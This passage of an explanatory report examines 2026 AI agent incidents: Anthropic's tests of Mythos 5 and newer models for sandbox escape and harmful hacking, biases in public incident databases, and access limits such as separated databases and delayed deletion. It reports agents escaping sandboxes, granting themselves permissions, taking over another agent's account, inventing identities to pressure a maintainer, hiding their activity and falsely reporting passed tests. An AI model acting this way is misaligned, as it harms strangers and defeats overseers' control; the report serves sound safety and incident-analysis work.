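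Mythos 5 would have stopped the attack if it had been told the facts more plainly, and a more cautious model with only the facts Mythos 5 had would probably have stopped too. Its false belief explains why it did not recognise its actions as an attack on strangers, and its disposition explains why it continued despite a large amount of contrary evidence. Both causes were also present in the ticket firm's agent.

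### Newer models in simulation

Replaying a few incidents cannot establish how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic also built new scenarios. An automated auditor, also a language model, simulated the model's surroundings and tried to draw out bad behaviour. One scenario was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Others were ordinary software and data jobs that a model could complete only by probing its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, or breaking out of it.

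| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but only the sandbox results suggest steady progress. On the capture-the-flag task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully somewhat more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier there, and the newer models seem to be roughly back to the earlier level. The sandbox results also show that the tendency to cross boundaries extends beyond hacking exercises.

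In a third scenario, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models attacked the simulated company. Anthropic had also trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat for reward, and that version attacked the company in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's account of why its own models behaved as they did, though Anthropic's simulation was much simpler than the original attack.

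A basic problem with the capture-the-flag results is that every model that took a severely harmful action had written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were more careful because they recognized less often that they were in a simulation.

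A simulation can't show whether a model would make the same excuse on the real internet, because a model that correctly detects a test and treats it as harmless can get the same score as one that would wrongly call a real company a test. The newer models took severe actions less often than Mythos 5 even when they had concluded that the environment was fake, a result in their favour that does not depend on detection.

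Researchers cannot repeat the experiment on real victims. More realistic simulations would help, but Anthropic already includes these scenarios in its standard testing before release. If developers adjust training until models pass, good scores may become weaker evidence of how a model would behave in an unfamiliar scenario, because the model may have learned to handle these specific ones.

### The search for a cause in training

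Anthropic also investigated whether its models' training had caused the biased reasoning. If the rewards had been teaching models to reason this way, the behaviour should have become more common as training continued.

An automated classifier did flag milder forms in about 2 to 4% of training episodes for the five models Anthropic compared. In the largest category for Mythos 5, the model noted that it was breaking an instruction but continued because the tests would not check for it. The rate for Mythos 5 fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training, and it did not clearly rise in any model. Anthropic concluded that its rewards were not obviously encouraging biased reasoning overall. A small group of tasks could still have strengthened a rare kind without affecting the overall rate.

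One possible cause is the excuse that the environment isn't real. In some badly designed computer tasks, models tried to finish by inventing data or guessing passwords, and justified this by writing that the website was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of all training episodes for Mythos 5. In the relevant task families, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training, which was far above that of any other model Anthropic measured, to 0.14% late in training.

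The websites in those tasks really were simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This favours the false-belief explanation, because the assumption would usually have been correct during training. But an agent that can't reliably tell a simulation from the real world needs to behave well in both. The assumption also doesn't explain why a model would think that using a colleague's credit card without permission is acceptable in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in one training task.

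The clearest evidence about training comes from a choice that Anthropic made between two versions of Mythos 5 and now regards as a mistake. The first version had practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. The second had no such practice, and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

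Anthropic later took a checkpoint from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of these alignment tasks. The original checkpoint averaged about 5.2 on 12 simulated scenarios scored from 1 to 10 for the severity of biased reasoning. The branch trained on the broader set averaged about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2.

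This experiment comes closer to showing a cause than the search through training records, because it changed the training and measured the result. It suggests that developers can reduce the tendency without making a model more knowledgeable about its surroundings. But the released model's rewards had also changed in another way, so the missing tasks may not account for the whole difference. Several older models scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale but behaved better in the capture-the-flag scenario, so the score doesn't measure everything that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

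### METR's questions for an outside inquiry

Anthropic designed these experiments, chose which results to publish and judged its own models. Its reversal is credible partly because it made the company look worse. Anthropic also concluded that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment and that current training methods can probably correct the faults. These conclusions are more reassuring, so they deserve more scrutiny. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyse it, but not the transcripts of the other incidents.

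On 28 July 2026, two days before Anthropic's first report, METR set out what an external investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. It also wants them to ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances.

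METR also says investigators should try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause.

According to Anthropic's assessment, each run involved a single model, and there was no sign that the models had tried to conceal what they had done. The usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. Anthropic later tested another control, the classifier that screens actions in Claude Code's automatic mode, and found that it would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal research model, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

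The answers to the questions about worse behaviour and about remedies are weaker because they rely on simulations. To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, reconstruct the incidents from complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data. It would also like them to be able to retrain the models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

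On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This separate incident would make a useful comparison because an accidental connection cannot explain it. As Anthropic notes, the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic did not include the transcripts in its September analysis but plans to assess them.

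METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four hacking incidents, for an initial term of eight weeks with an option to extend. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it, which is far more than the Hugging Face investigators had. METR does not appear to have published its findings by late November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was about the use of AI in the company's research and was separate from this inquiry.

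## What the public record of incidents leaves out

Anthropic could rerun its incidents because it had the transcripts. Anyone outside the companies who wants to know how agents usually fail has to work from the failures that became public, and these are a poor sample of all failures.

### How a failure becomes public

A failure usually becomes public only if someone notices it, thinks it worth reporting, has a screenshot and posts it. Other users share the post, and a journalist may then write it up. Lemkin, Gupta, Crane and Yue all told their own stories online.

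Agents often help their failures get reported by describing them. "I panicked instead of thinking" fits in a headline, as does an agent's own list of the rules it broke. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that took a stranger off the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia to make room for its user. The agent later apologised but could not restore the stranger's place. The stranger had no transcript and could easily have blamed the gym's booking software.

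Many errors leave nothing that people can quote in a public report. Suppose an agent copies a supplier's invoices into a spreadsheet, misreads the currency on thirty of them and reports that it has finished. The firm may never notice. If an accountant finds the mistake six months later, she has no message from the agent admitting it and may not even know that an agent did the work. An agent that breaks a rule and hides it well also leaves little evidence for anyone to publish.

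### "Scheming in the wild"

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collects such posts systematically. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which needs only one of those two elements, so a single unwanted deletion can qualify even if the agent hid nothing.

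The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI and include an image or a link to a shared chat. It also had to contain either a word or phrase suggesting misbehaviour, such as "lie", "bypass" or "without permission", or an expression of alarm, such as "yikes". The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

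Two human experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. They agreed with each other at 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. The model therefore seems to read a post much as an expert would, but neither can tell from a screenshot what happened outside it. About three quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post's credibility was in some doubt. Only one incident, crabby-rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, scored 8, and none scored 9.

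Opus 4.6 was instructed to classify doubtful cases as "mundane errors". That rule is sensible for finding scheming, but a collection that excludes mundane errors can't show how common they are. The 698 incidents are therefore not evidence that agents fail mainly because of their dispositions.

Some plain errors probably got into the collection anyway. When a user told Antigravity, a Google coding tool, to clear a cache, it deleted everything on the user's D: drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues themselves say it misinterpreted the instruction. They list Yue's inbox as a case of an agent ignoring repeated orders to stop, although no one can tell from her screenshots whether those orders reached the model. They concede that limited ability may better explain the more severe harms in their collection, including deleted databases and the outage involving Kiro.

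Merging posts about the same incident was also difficult. The researchers correctly counted Yue's story, which accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, as one incident. But they split a group of five posts about Replit into five incidents because they judged the posts too far apart in time to concern the same event. Two of the five, from October and December 2025, describe the deletion of a production database, and the October post mentions a code freeze and more than 1,200 executive records. This is evidently Lemkin's database, which the agent deleted in July, before the study period began. Two others describe the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. A few extra incidents hardly change a total of 698, but the example shows that the study dates incidents by when people posted about them, which may be months after they happened.

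### Growth without a denominator

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold, and the number reacting negatively to AI grew about 1.3-fold. The rise in incidents was statistically significant, even after the researchers controlled for the volume of both kinds of post.

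These comparisons make it unlikely that people were simply talking more about misbehaving AI. But the amount people talk about agents is a poor measure of how much they use them. The number of incidents in the record is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = agent sessions × failures per session × chance that a failure is posted and found

The study's count of reported failures depends on how many sessions people run, how often agents fail in them, and how often people post about those failures. If people ran 3.5 times as many sessions and became 1.4 times as likely to post about a failure, the count would rise 4.9-fold (3.5 × 1.4) even if the agents behaved no worse. Both changes are plausible. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and developers released several new coding models during the study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that wider use, more capable models, changes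 in reporting and changes in the models' propensities could each explain the rise, and that their method can't separate them.

Even a count of sessions might not be enough to measure how often agents misbehave. An agent that works for six hours has more chances to disobey than one that works for six minutes, so failures per session could rise just because sessions got longer. The ideal denominator would be the number of occasions on which an agent could have misbehaved, whether or not it did.

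The same centre now runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks these posts continuously with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives figures from the Observatory's 28 August report: 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 in 2026 so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) draws on findings that the Observatory shared with the Guardian, and its headline presents the July figure as a record.

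June had unusually few recorded incidents, so part of the near-doubling in July was a return to normal. Without June and July, the year's total is 1,200, which averages 240 a month over January to May, or about 200 if the total also includes most of August. July's 306 incidents average 9.9 a day, while the earlier study found 10.0 a day in the 32 days to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, agents' recorded misbehaviour was about as frequent in July as in late winter. The attack on Hugging Face also became news in July, which may have made users more willing to post about their own agents.

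Some retellings ignore the distinction between reports and behaviour. Common Dreams opened its account of the March study by saying that chatbots "are increasingly going rogue".

*Profitable Panic*, a post in AI Central's newsletter, makes the opposite complaint, that the press covers AI incidents as it covers plane crashes and never reports the many systems that run without trouble. That is a good reason not to use the news to estimate how often AI systems fail. It doesn't help explain the failures, because leaving out the successes doesn't change the proportion of failures caused by error rather than disposition.

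The collection is most useful for showing that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory at all. In one incident, OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its chain of thought that it was in a read-only mode, then gave itself more permissions and wrote a file. In another, an agent that had lost its access to the chat service Discord took over a second agent's account and went on posting. If the screenshots are genuine, a single case refutes the claim that only contrived experiments produce such behaviour, even if the total number of agent runs is unknown.

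### One thousand failures

The public record could mislead readers about why agents fail. Suppose agents fail 1,000 times, 900 times through plain errors and 100 times by disregarding an instruction they understood. Plain errors are dull or go unnoticed, so only 2% become public. Disregarded instructions make better stories, so 40% do. The record would then contain 18 plain errors and 40 disregarded instructions, so disregarded instructions would make up about 69% of public incidents but only 10% of all failures.

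The record then contains 18 plain errors and 40 disregarded instructions. Anyone who classifies all 58 cases correctly will conclude that 69% of failures (40 ÷ 58) come from the agents' dispositions, when the true share is 10%.

More cases would not correct the share. With 100,000 failures, the record would hold 5,800 cases and the share would still be 69%. The distortion depends on how much more likely one kind of failure is to become public than the other, which here is 20 times (40% ÷ 2%). The true odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 20 gives the odds in the record, 20 to 9. The table keeps the true share at 10% and changes only that difference in likelihood.

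| Chance that a disregarded instruction becomes public, compared with a plain error | Share of the record that looks dispositional |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 5% |
| Equally likely | 10% |
| 5 times as likely | 36% |
| 20 times as likely | 69% |

Nobody has measured how likely a disposition failure is to enter the record relative to a competence failure. That ratio would let us calculate the true share of each from the record. There are reasons to think it is well above one for failures that users see. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their posts to favour behaviour dramatic enough to make people report it. Their search terms and scoring rules also favour disobedience, as does METR's rule of listing only actions clearly against the user's intention. Errors sometimes become famous too, as the one involving Gupta's files did, but his agent's vivid apology may have contributed to that.

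### What companies and agents keep hidden

The record may also understate disregard, as in the first row of the table. According to Eastern Eye, most of the Observatory's cases in 2026 came from software developers describing their own work, but developers at a bank or an AI company often can't post a transcript without breaching confidentiality.

Secrecy may bias the record by hiding disregarded instructions more than other kinds of failure. AI companies use their newest models internally before customers can, and they run tests with some safeguards switched off, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. According to Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), Tommy Shaffer Shane, who manages policy work at the centre, said that companies do not necessarily monitor every setting where such behaviour could appear, especially when they use models internally.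 Companies also choose how to describe the failures they disclose. Amazon, for example, changed how the Kiro outage was classified by attributing it to user error.

Disclosure can also be slow. AI Central reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government that an agent had accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. In July, an Anthropic model under automated testing sent an invented tip to a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Most of what the newsletter calls a two-month gap passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The tip had gone into the site's spam filter, so nobody in Philadelphia had reason to report it either.

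Some harm caused by AI agents may be recorded under another cause. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had sent its services millions of automated requests, and it believes these may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Until somebody traced the requests, the outage would have looked like an ordinary technical fault.

Deception by the agents themselves is harder to correct for. AISI, which funds the Observatory, catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused. According to Scientific American, when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The institute knew what the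 agent was planning because it had run the test, but the maintainer could see only a suspicious contributor and might never have learned that it was an AI.

Agents that deceive well are less likely to be caught, so the recorded cases of deception are mostly clumsy ones. This limits METR's conclusion that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents it lists, because METR could list only incidents that somebody had caught. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of the four intrusions by its agents, even though that agent had not tried to hide. Verma (2026) argues more broadly in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

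The record would be empty of deception if agents deceived perfectly or if they never deceived at all, so an empty record does not establish that a large amount of deception is hidden. Among the failures that ordinary users see, the record probably exaggerates disregard. Nobody outside the companies has the data to say how much the record understates it in internal use or when agents conceal it skillfully.

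### What the incident databases record

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor cover far more than agents, and both draw mainly on the news. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, fewer than half as many as the Observatory counted in July alone. The two count different things. An AI Incident Database entry links an event to published reports about it, and the harm may be entirely a person's doing. In Incident 1697, for example, a former police officer in California used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners.

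The OECD's automated monitor held about 18,700 entries in late 2026. It gathers news articles and sorts the events they report into incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, and hazards, in which harm was plausible but had not occurred. For instance, the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) classes laboratory findings on deception as a hazard because nobody had reported real harm. The monitor treats articles mainly about society's or governments' responses as "complementary information".

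These labels give little information about causes, and the entries are only as reliable as the reporting behind them. The headline of one OECD entry presents it as fact that Claude Fable 5 led a software company to lay off most of its developers, but the source is a claim in a viral Reddit post. The monitor also recorded the news about the Observatory's July count as an entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which lists more than 300 reported incidents as one event. Adding the totals from different databases would therefore be meaningless.

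Trends in the databases can mislead too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports. According to MIT, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Competence failures may not have become less common, because their share also falls when other incidents increase. Over the same years, the share involving fraud and manipulation rose, and systems that generate images, voices and video came to account for about half of all reported incidents. If errors stay at 100 a year while other incidents grow from 100 to 300, the share due to error falls from 50% to 25%.

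Ezell and colleagues argue that incident databases cannot be used to identify causes because they lack the agents' logs and details of the systems and tools. They cite other researchers' example of a self-driving vehicle that had two accidents with similar harms, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A database without that context might list both as collisions with the same technical cause, although the remedies would differ.

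### What an incident report should contain

In a paper partly from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include the parts of the activity log that can be shared without exposing private data. Reports would also give the exact version of the model and of the system around it, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. They would list each tool, what it allowed the agent to do, and what credentials it required.

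Developers and deployers would keep the more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it. This includes the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness, the model's reasoning, and a record of recent changes to the system. For each tool, it includes any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

Records like these would settle several of the open questions about the Replit, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw deletions.

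Incident reports need to record more when agents work in groups. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, lists an agent's memory, its connections to other agents, the messages they exchanged and the intermediate states of any helper agents. An investigator with only one agent's log from the Hugging Face attack could not have told where its "GO" came from.

All this depends on the logs still existing. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies, while some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Under the default, the log of an invoicing mistake would be gone by the time an accountant found it six months later. The logs of a dramatic breach reported the same day are much more likely to survive, so short retention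 adds to the bias against quiet errors. Keeping logs longer takes more storage and reduces users' privacy.

Companies also have little incentive to share findings that embarrass them. The EU's AI Act requires the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the public may never see those reports. This kind of secrecy also occurs outside AI. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that after a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026, a Microsoft executive posted a shortened report on X, while the full one seemed to be available only to customers until somebody put it on Reddit.

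Arab48 reports that the Observatory wants a legal duty to report serious incidents, and that Shaffer Shane has asked companies to disclose minor ones and near misses too. Near misses would be especially useful for diagnosis. If an agent tries to delete a live database and its permissions block it, the attempt reveals as much about the agent as a successful deletion would. But no customer has lost anything, so nobody has a reason to post about it.

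*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes the analysis of a single incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from the analysis of many, which looks for patterns. Better reports would mainly improve the analysis of single incidents. Even many perfect reports would give the wrong share of dispositional failures if companies or users were more likely to report one kind of failure than the other.

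To find the true share, somebody would have to examine failures that nobody reported. Developers are best placed to do this, since they hold the internal monitoring data that Shaffer Shane and colleagues say could establish how often particular behaviours occur. A company could draw 10,000 agent sessions at random and have reviewers compare what each agent did with what its user asked for. The reviewers would have to check the agent's actions rather than rely on its summary, which could hide the same failures from them that it hid from the user. But the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including a catastrophic action that happens once in a million sessions, so researchers would still have to learn about the rarest failures from incidents that people notice.

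## Whether limits on access make the cause irrelevant

A firm that gives an agent access to its database today has to protect the data without knowing how often agents fail through error and how often through disregard. Many engineers say it doesn't need to know, because an agent that can't reach the live records can't delete them, whether it is confused, careless or determined.

### How the protections work

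In the invented example, the ticket firm lost its bookings because its agent ran a reset command on a database it mistook for a test database. Several protections, each acting at a different point, could have stopped the command or limited the damage.

A program finds its database through a setting that holds an address and a password. When development and production are separate, the setting has a different value in each. According to Replit's *Development and production*, Replit's setting, `DATABASE_URL`, points to the development database while the user and the agent work on an app, and to the production database in the published app. An agent that resets "the database" from its workspace therefore wipes the development database, even if it is mistaken about which environment it is in. This protection fails if somebody pastes the production address into the workspace, as the ticket firm's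 programmer did, so a careful firm also sets its production server to reject connections from development machines.

A read-only credential lets its holder look up records but not change them, so the database server would have rejected the reset. The agent could still have looked up the latest booking and worked out where it was. But it could also have copied the customer list and sent it to a stranger. A short-lived credential expires after, say, an hour. It can't prevent a mistake within that hour, but an old key in a forgotten file, like the one PocketOS's agent found, would no longer work.

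A firm can require confirmation for dangerous commands that have legitimate uses. The harness or the database service holds the command, shows it to a person, and runs it only after that person gives an approval the agent can't forge. If the only safeguard is an instruction to ask first, confirmation still depends on the model following that instruction.

Delayed deletion accepts the command but carries it out later. In a simplified version of Railway's program that Abdelwahab has published, a request schedules the deletion for a future time, and the owner can cancel it until then. This helps only if somebody notices in time. With a 48-hour delay, a volume that an agent deletes at six on Friday evening is gone by six on Sunday, before the office reopens. The delay also applies only to whole volumes, so it would not help if an agent emptied the tables inside one.

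Backups help when every other safeguard has failed. SecureWorld recommends keeping them on separate storage, ideally in a separate account or with a separate company, so that a credential that can delete the original can't also delete the copy. A related method keeps a history of changes. Neon typically keeps this history for up to seven days, which lets Replit restore a database to any moment in that period, whereas a nightly copy lacks any changes made after it was taken.

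A written instruction such as "never touch production" has an effect only if the model gives it enough weight when it acts. SecureWorld therefore advises firms to treat written rules as guidance and to rely on system design for control. Instructions are still useful where nobody can build a barrier. A permission system can block a deletion, but it can't easily distinguish a fair blog post from a defamatory one.

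### What Replit changed

Replit began separating development and production databases in July 2025. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as then in beta. The agent now cannot modify the production database and can only read a replica, a copy that follows the original but accepts no changes. If a user deletes a whole production database by mistake, Replit can restore it within seven days.

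Separating the development and production databases would have saved Lemkin's records whatever the cause of the deletion. An agent that misunderstood its command and an agent that understood the freeze but ignored it would both have emptied only the development database.

The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies any changes in the structure of the development database to the production one. If the agent has deleted a column of customers' phone numbers in development, publishing deletes the real phone numbers too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. The last check is therefore the user, who may have chosen Replit because they can't program. For example, if the agent renamed the column and the user doesn't confirm that it was renamed, the data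 is lost.

Replit also took time to separate databases for all its users. Under the older system, a user who copied an app also copied its database address, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

The planning mode that Masad promised lets customers discuss changes without risking their code, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Lemkin was still fairly positive, telling Fortune that the changes were "good, important steps on a journey".

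### What Railway changed

Another Railway customer lost a volume this way on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, and a Railway employee replied that the documentation already described API deletions as permanent.

After Crane's loss, Railway began delaying both API deletions and the removal of backups. Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection built for AI tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool can reach. The tool then receives a short-lived credential and a fixed set of commands, and no token stays on the user's machine.

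Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true at most for that connection. PocketOS's agent found a token and sent its request directly to the API, and another agent that finds a token with broad permissions can do the same. The delay protects better because it applies no matter how the request arrives.

Railway still offered tokens that covered a whole account when Abdelwahab wrote, though he promised to make their scope more obvious. That change might have stopped Crane from storing the token, since he says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete volumes.

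The delay has caused customers little trouble. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer complained that a volume was still there after several attempts to delete it. Railway's support bot explained that the volume was in its 48-hour window, which even staff could not shorten.

### Why the diagnosis might wait

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and exceed what the user would approve, or it may misjudge what an action will affect. An attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent read. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not seeing this in practice at the time. Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action.

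This argument is strong for a firm that uses agents, because the firm can narrow a credential long before anyone finds the cause of a failure. The narrower credential also stays in place when the firm switches to a new model.

Suppose a firm's agents take 50,000 actions a year and one in 10,000 is a destructive error, which makes five errors a year. If the agents work directly on the live system, all five do damage there. If the firm separates development from the live system and the errors are blind slips, all five hit the development copy instead. The firm protects the live system without finding out why any of the errors happened.

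Now suppose that two of the five come from an agent that, when the barrier blocks it, looks for other access, and that it finds a working credential half the time. On average, one error a year now reaches the live system:

errors reaching the live system = 5 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1

The firm should still separate its systems, because doing so cuts its losses from five to one. But the remaining loss involves an agent that would look for a way round a barrier, which was true of only two of the original five. As barriers get better at stopping slips, more of the remaining harm depends on how agents respond to being blocked.

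A better model could even make matters worse. If the next version makes four errors a year instead of five, two-fifths of them still involve a search for access, and that search now succeeds nine times in ten, then 4 × 2/5 × 9/10, or about 1.4 errors a year, would affect the live system, up from one.

### Failures that depend on the barrier

Access limits work equally well against every cause of failure only if the agent's errors are no more likely to occur where the limits are weak. Suppose a firm has 200 settings files and one of them contains a stray production key. An agent that makes a mistake while using one file at random has a 1 in 200 chance of using that key, but an agent that searches all 200 files for a key will find it.

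Whether limits on access stop an agent depends mainly on what it does after it meets an obstacle, which doesn't quite match the distinction between competence and disposition. An agent that knowingly breaks a freeze but uses only the access it already has can't get past a separated database any more than a confused agent can. An agent that sincerely believes it may use any key on the machine might get past it. PocketOS's agent met an obstacle when its key didn't match, and it went looking for another key.

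Agents in the 2026 intrusions often treated limits as obstacles to get past. Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" if more capable agents keep the same motives.

If the firm removes the stray key and leaves no other access to find, it doesn't matter how hard an agent looks. A firm can come close to this for some protections. A backup on a disk that is disconnected from every network, for example, is safe from a determined agent as well as a clumsy one. But an agent can't do much work on a system sealed off like that, and a working system gains new keys, settings and connections every week. To rely on access limits alone, the firm would have to find every gap before the agent did.

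### Approval fatigue and the cost of limits

Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard the more it is used. Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* took the 93% figure as an admission that human approval was not a meaningful check.

A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most of the prompts are for harmless commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught the command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

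The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own data. Anthropic also published the result to support a product, an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews most commands instead of the user. But low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse as a session went on, since the stakes never changed.

People seem to pay more attention when the question is rarer and easier to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but 3% of individual permission requests. If the firm with 50,000 actions required approval for every one, its staff would see about 200 prompts each working day and, at the testers' average rate, would miss more than four of the five errors. If the firm required approval only for deletions in production, its staff might see one prompt a week and would have good reason to read it.

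Users who tire of permission prompts also switch them off. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience.

Barriers that don't rely on anyone's attention have a different drawback. Anthropic describes a sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Limits also slow people down. Anthropic says business customers who adopted the automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the most enthusiastic users may have been the first to adopt it.

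This inconvenience matters for safety as well as productivity, because it leads people to bypass the limits. The ticket firm's programmer presumably pasted the production key into the settings file because it made debugging easier. A read-only replica like Replit's is a good compromise, because the agent can investigate faults that appear only with real data without anyone giving it a key that can delete that data.

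### Safety as a runtime contract

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) generalize the case for access limits in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They argue that safety should be a set of conditions the harness enforces while the agent runs, so that safety doesn't depend on trusting the model.

The contract's preventive side consists of sandboxes, permission checks, filters and monitors. Its evidential side requires proof that a separate program can check before the harness accepts a task as complete. A chain of thought is only "soft" evidence because it depends on the model's own account being accurate. A fresh test run and a comparison of the database before and after the task are both "hard" evidence.

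The harness keeps this evidence in a log that is difficult to alter. Each entry *e* carries a code *h*, which a fixed function *H* calculates from the entry and the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If anyone changes an entry, its code and all the later ones no longer match. An agent with write access to the entire log could recalculate every code, so the log must also be stored where the agent can't change it.

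Requiring hard evidence would have addressed one of Lemkin's complaints, because a harness that ran the unit test itself would have caught the false report that the test had passed. But checking evidence after an action can't prevent a deletion. Ng and colleagues accept this, and say that destructive actions also need a permission check, a sandbox or human approval beforehand.

Their main evidence for the preventive side is a survey of 52 incidents involving language models and agents between March 2016 and January 2026. They judged that a working harness could have fully prevented 40 and limited another 11. They attributed only one incident mainly to a system's internal goals, and it involved CICERO, Meta's program for playing the strategy game Diplomacy.

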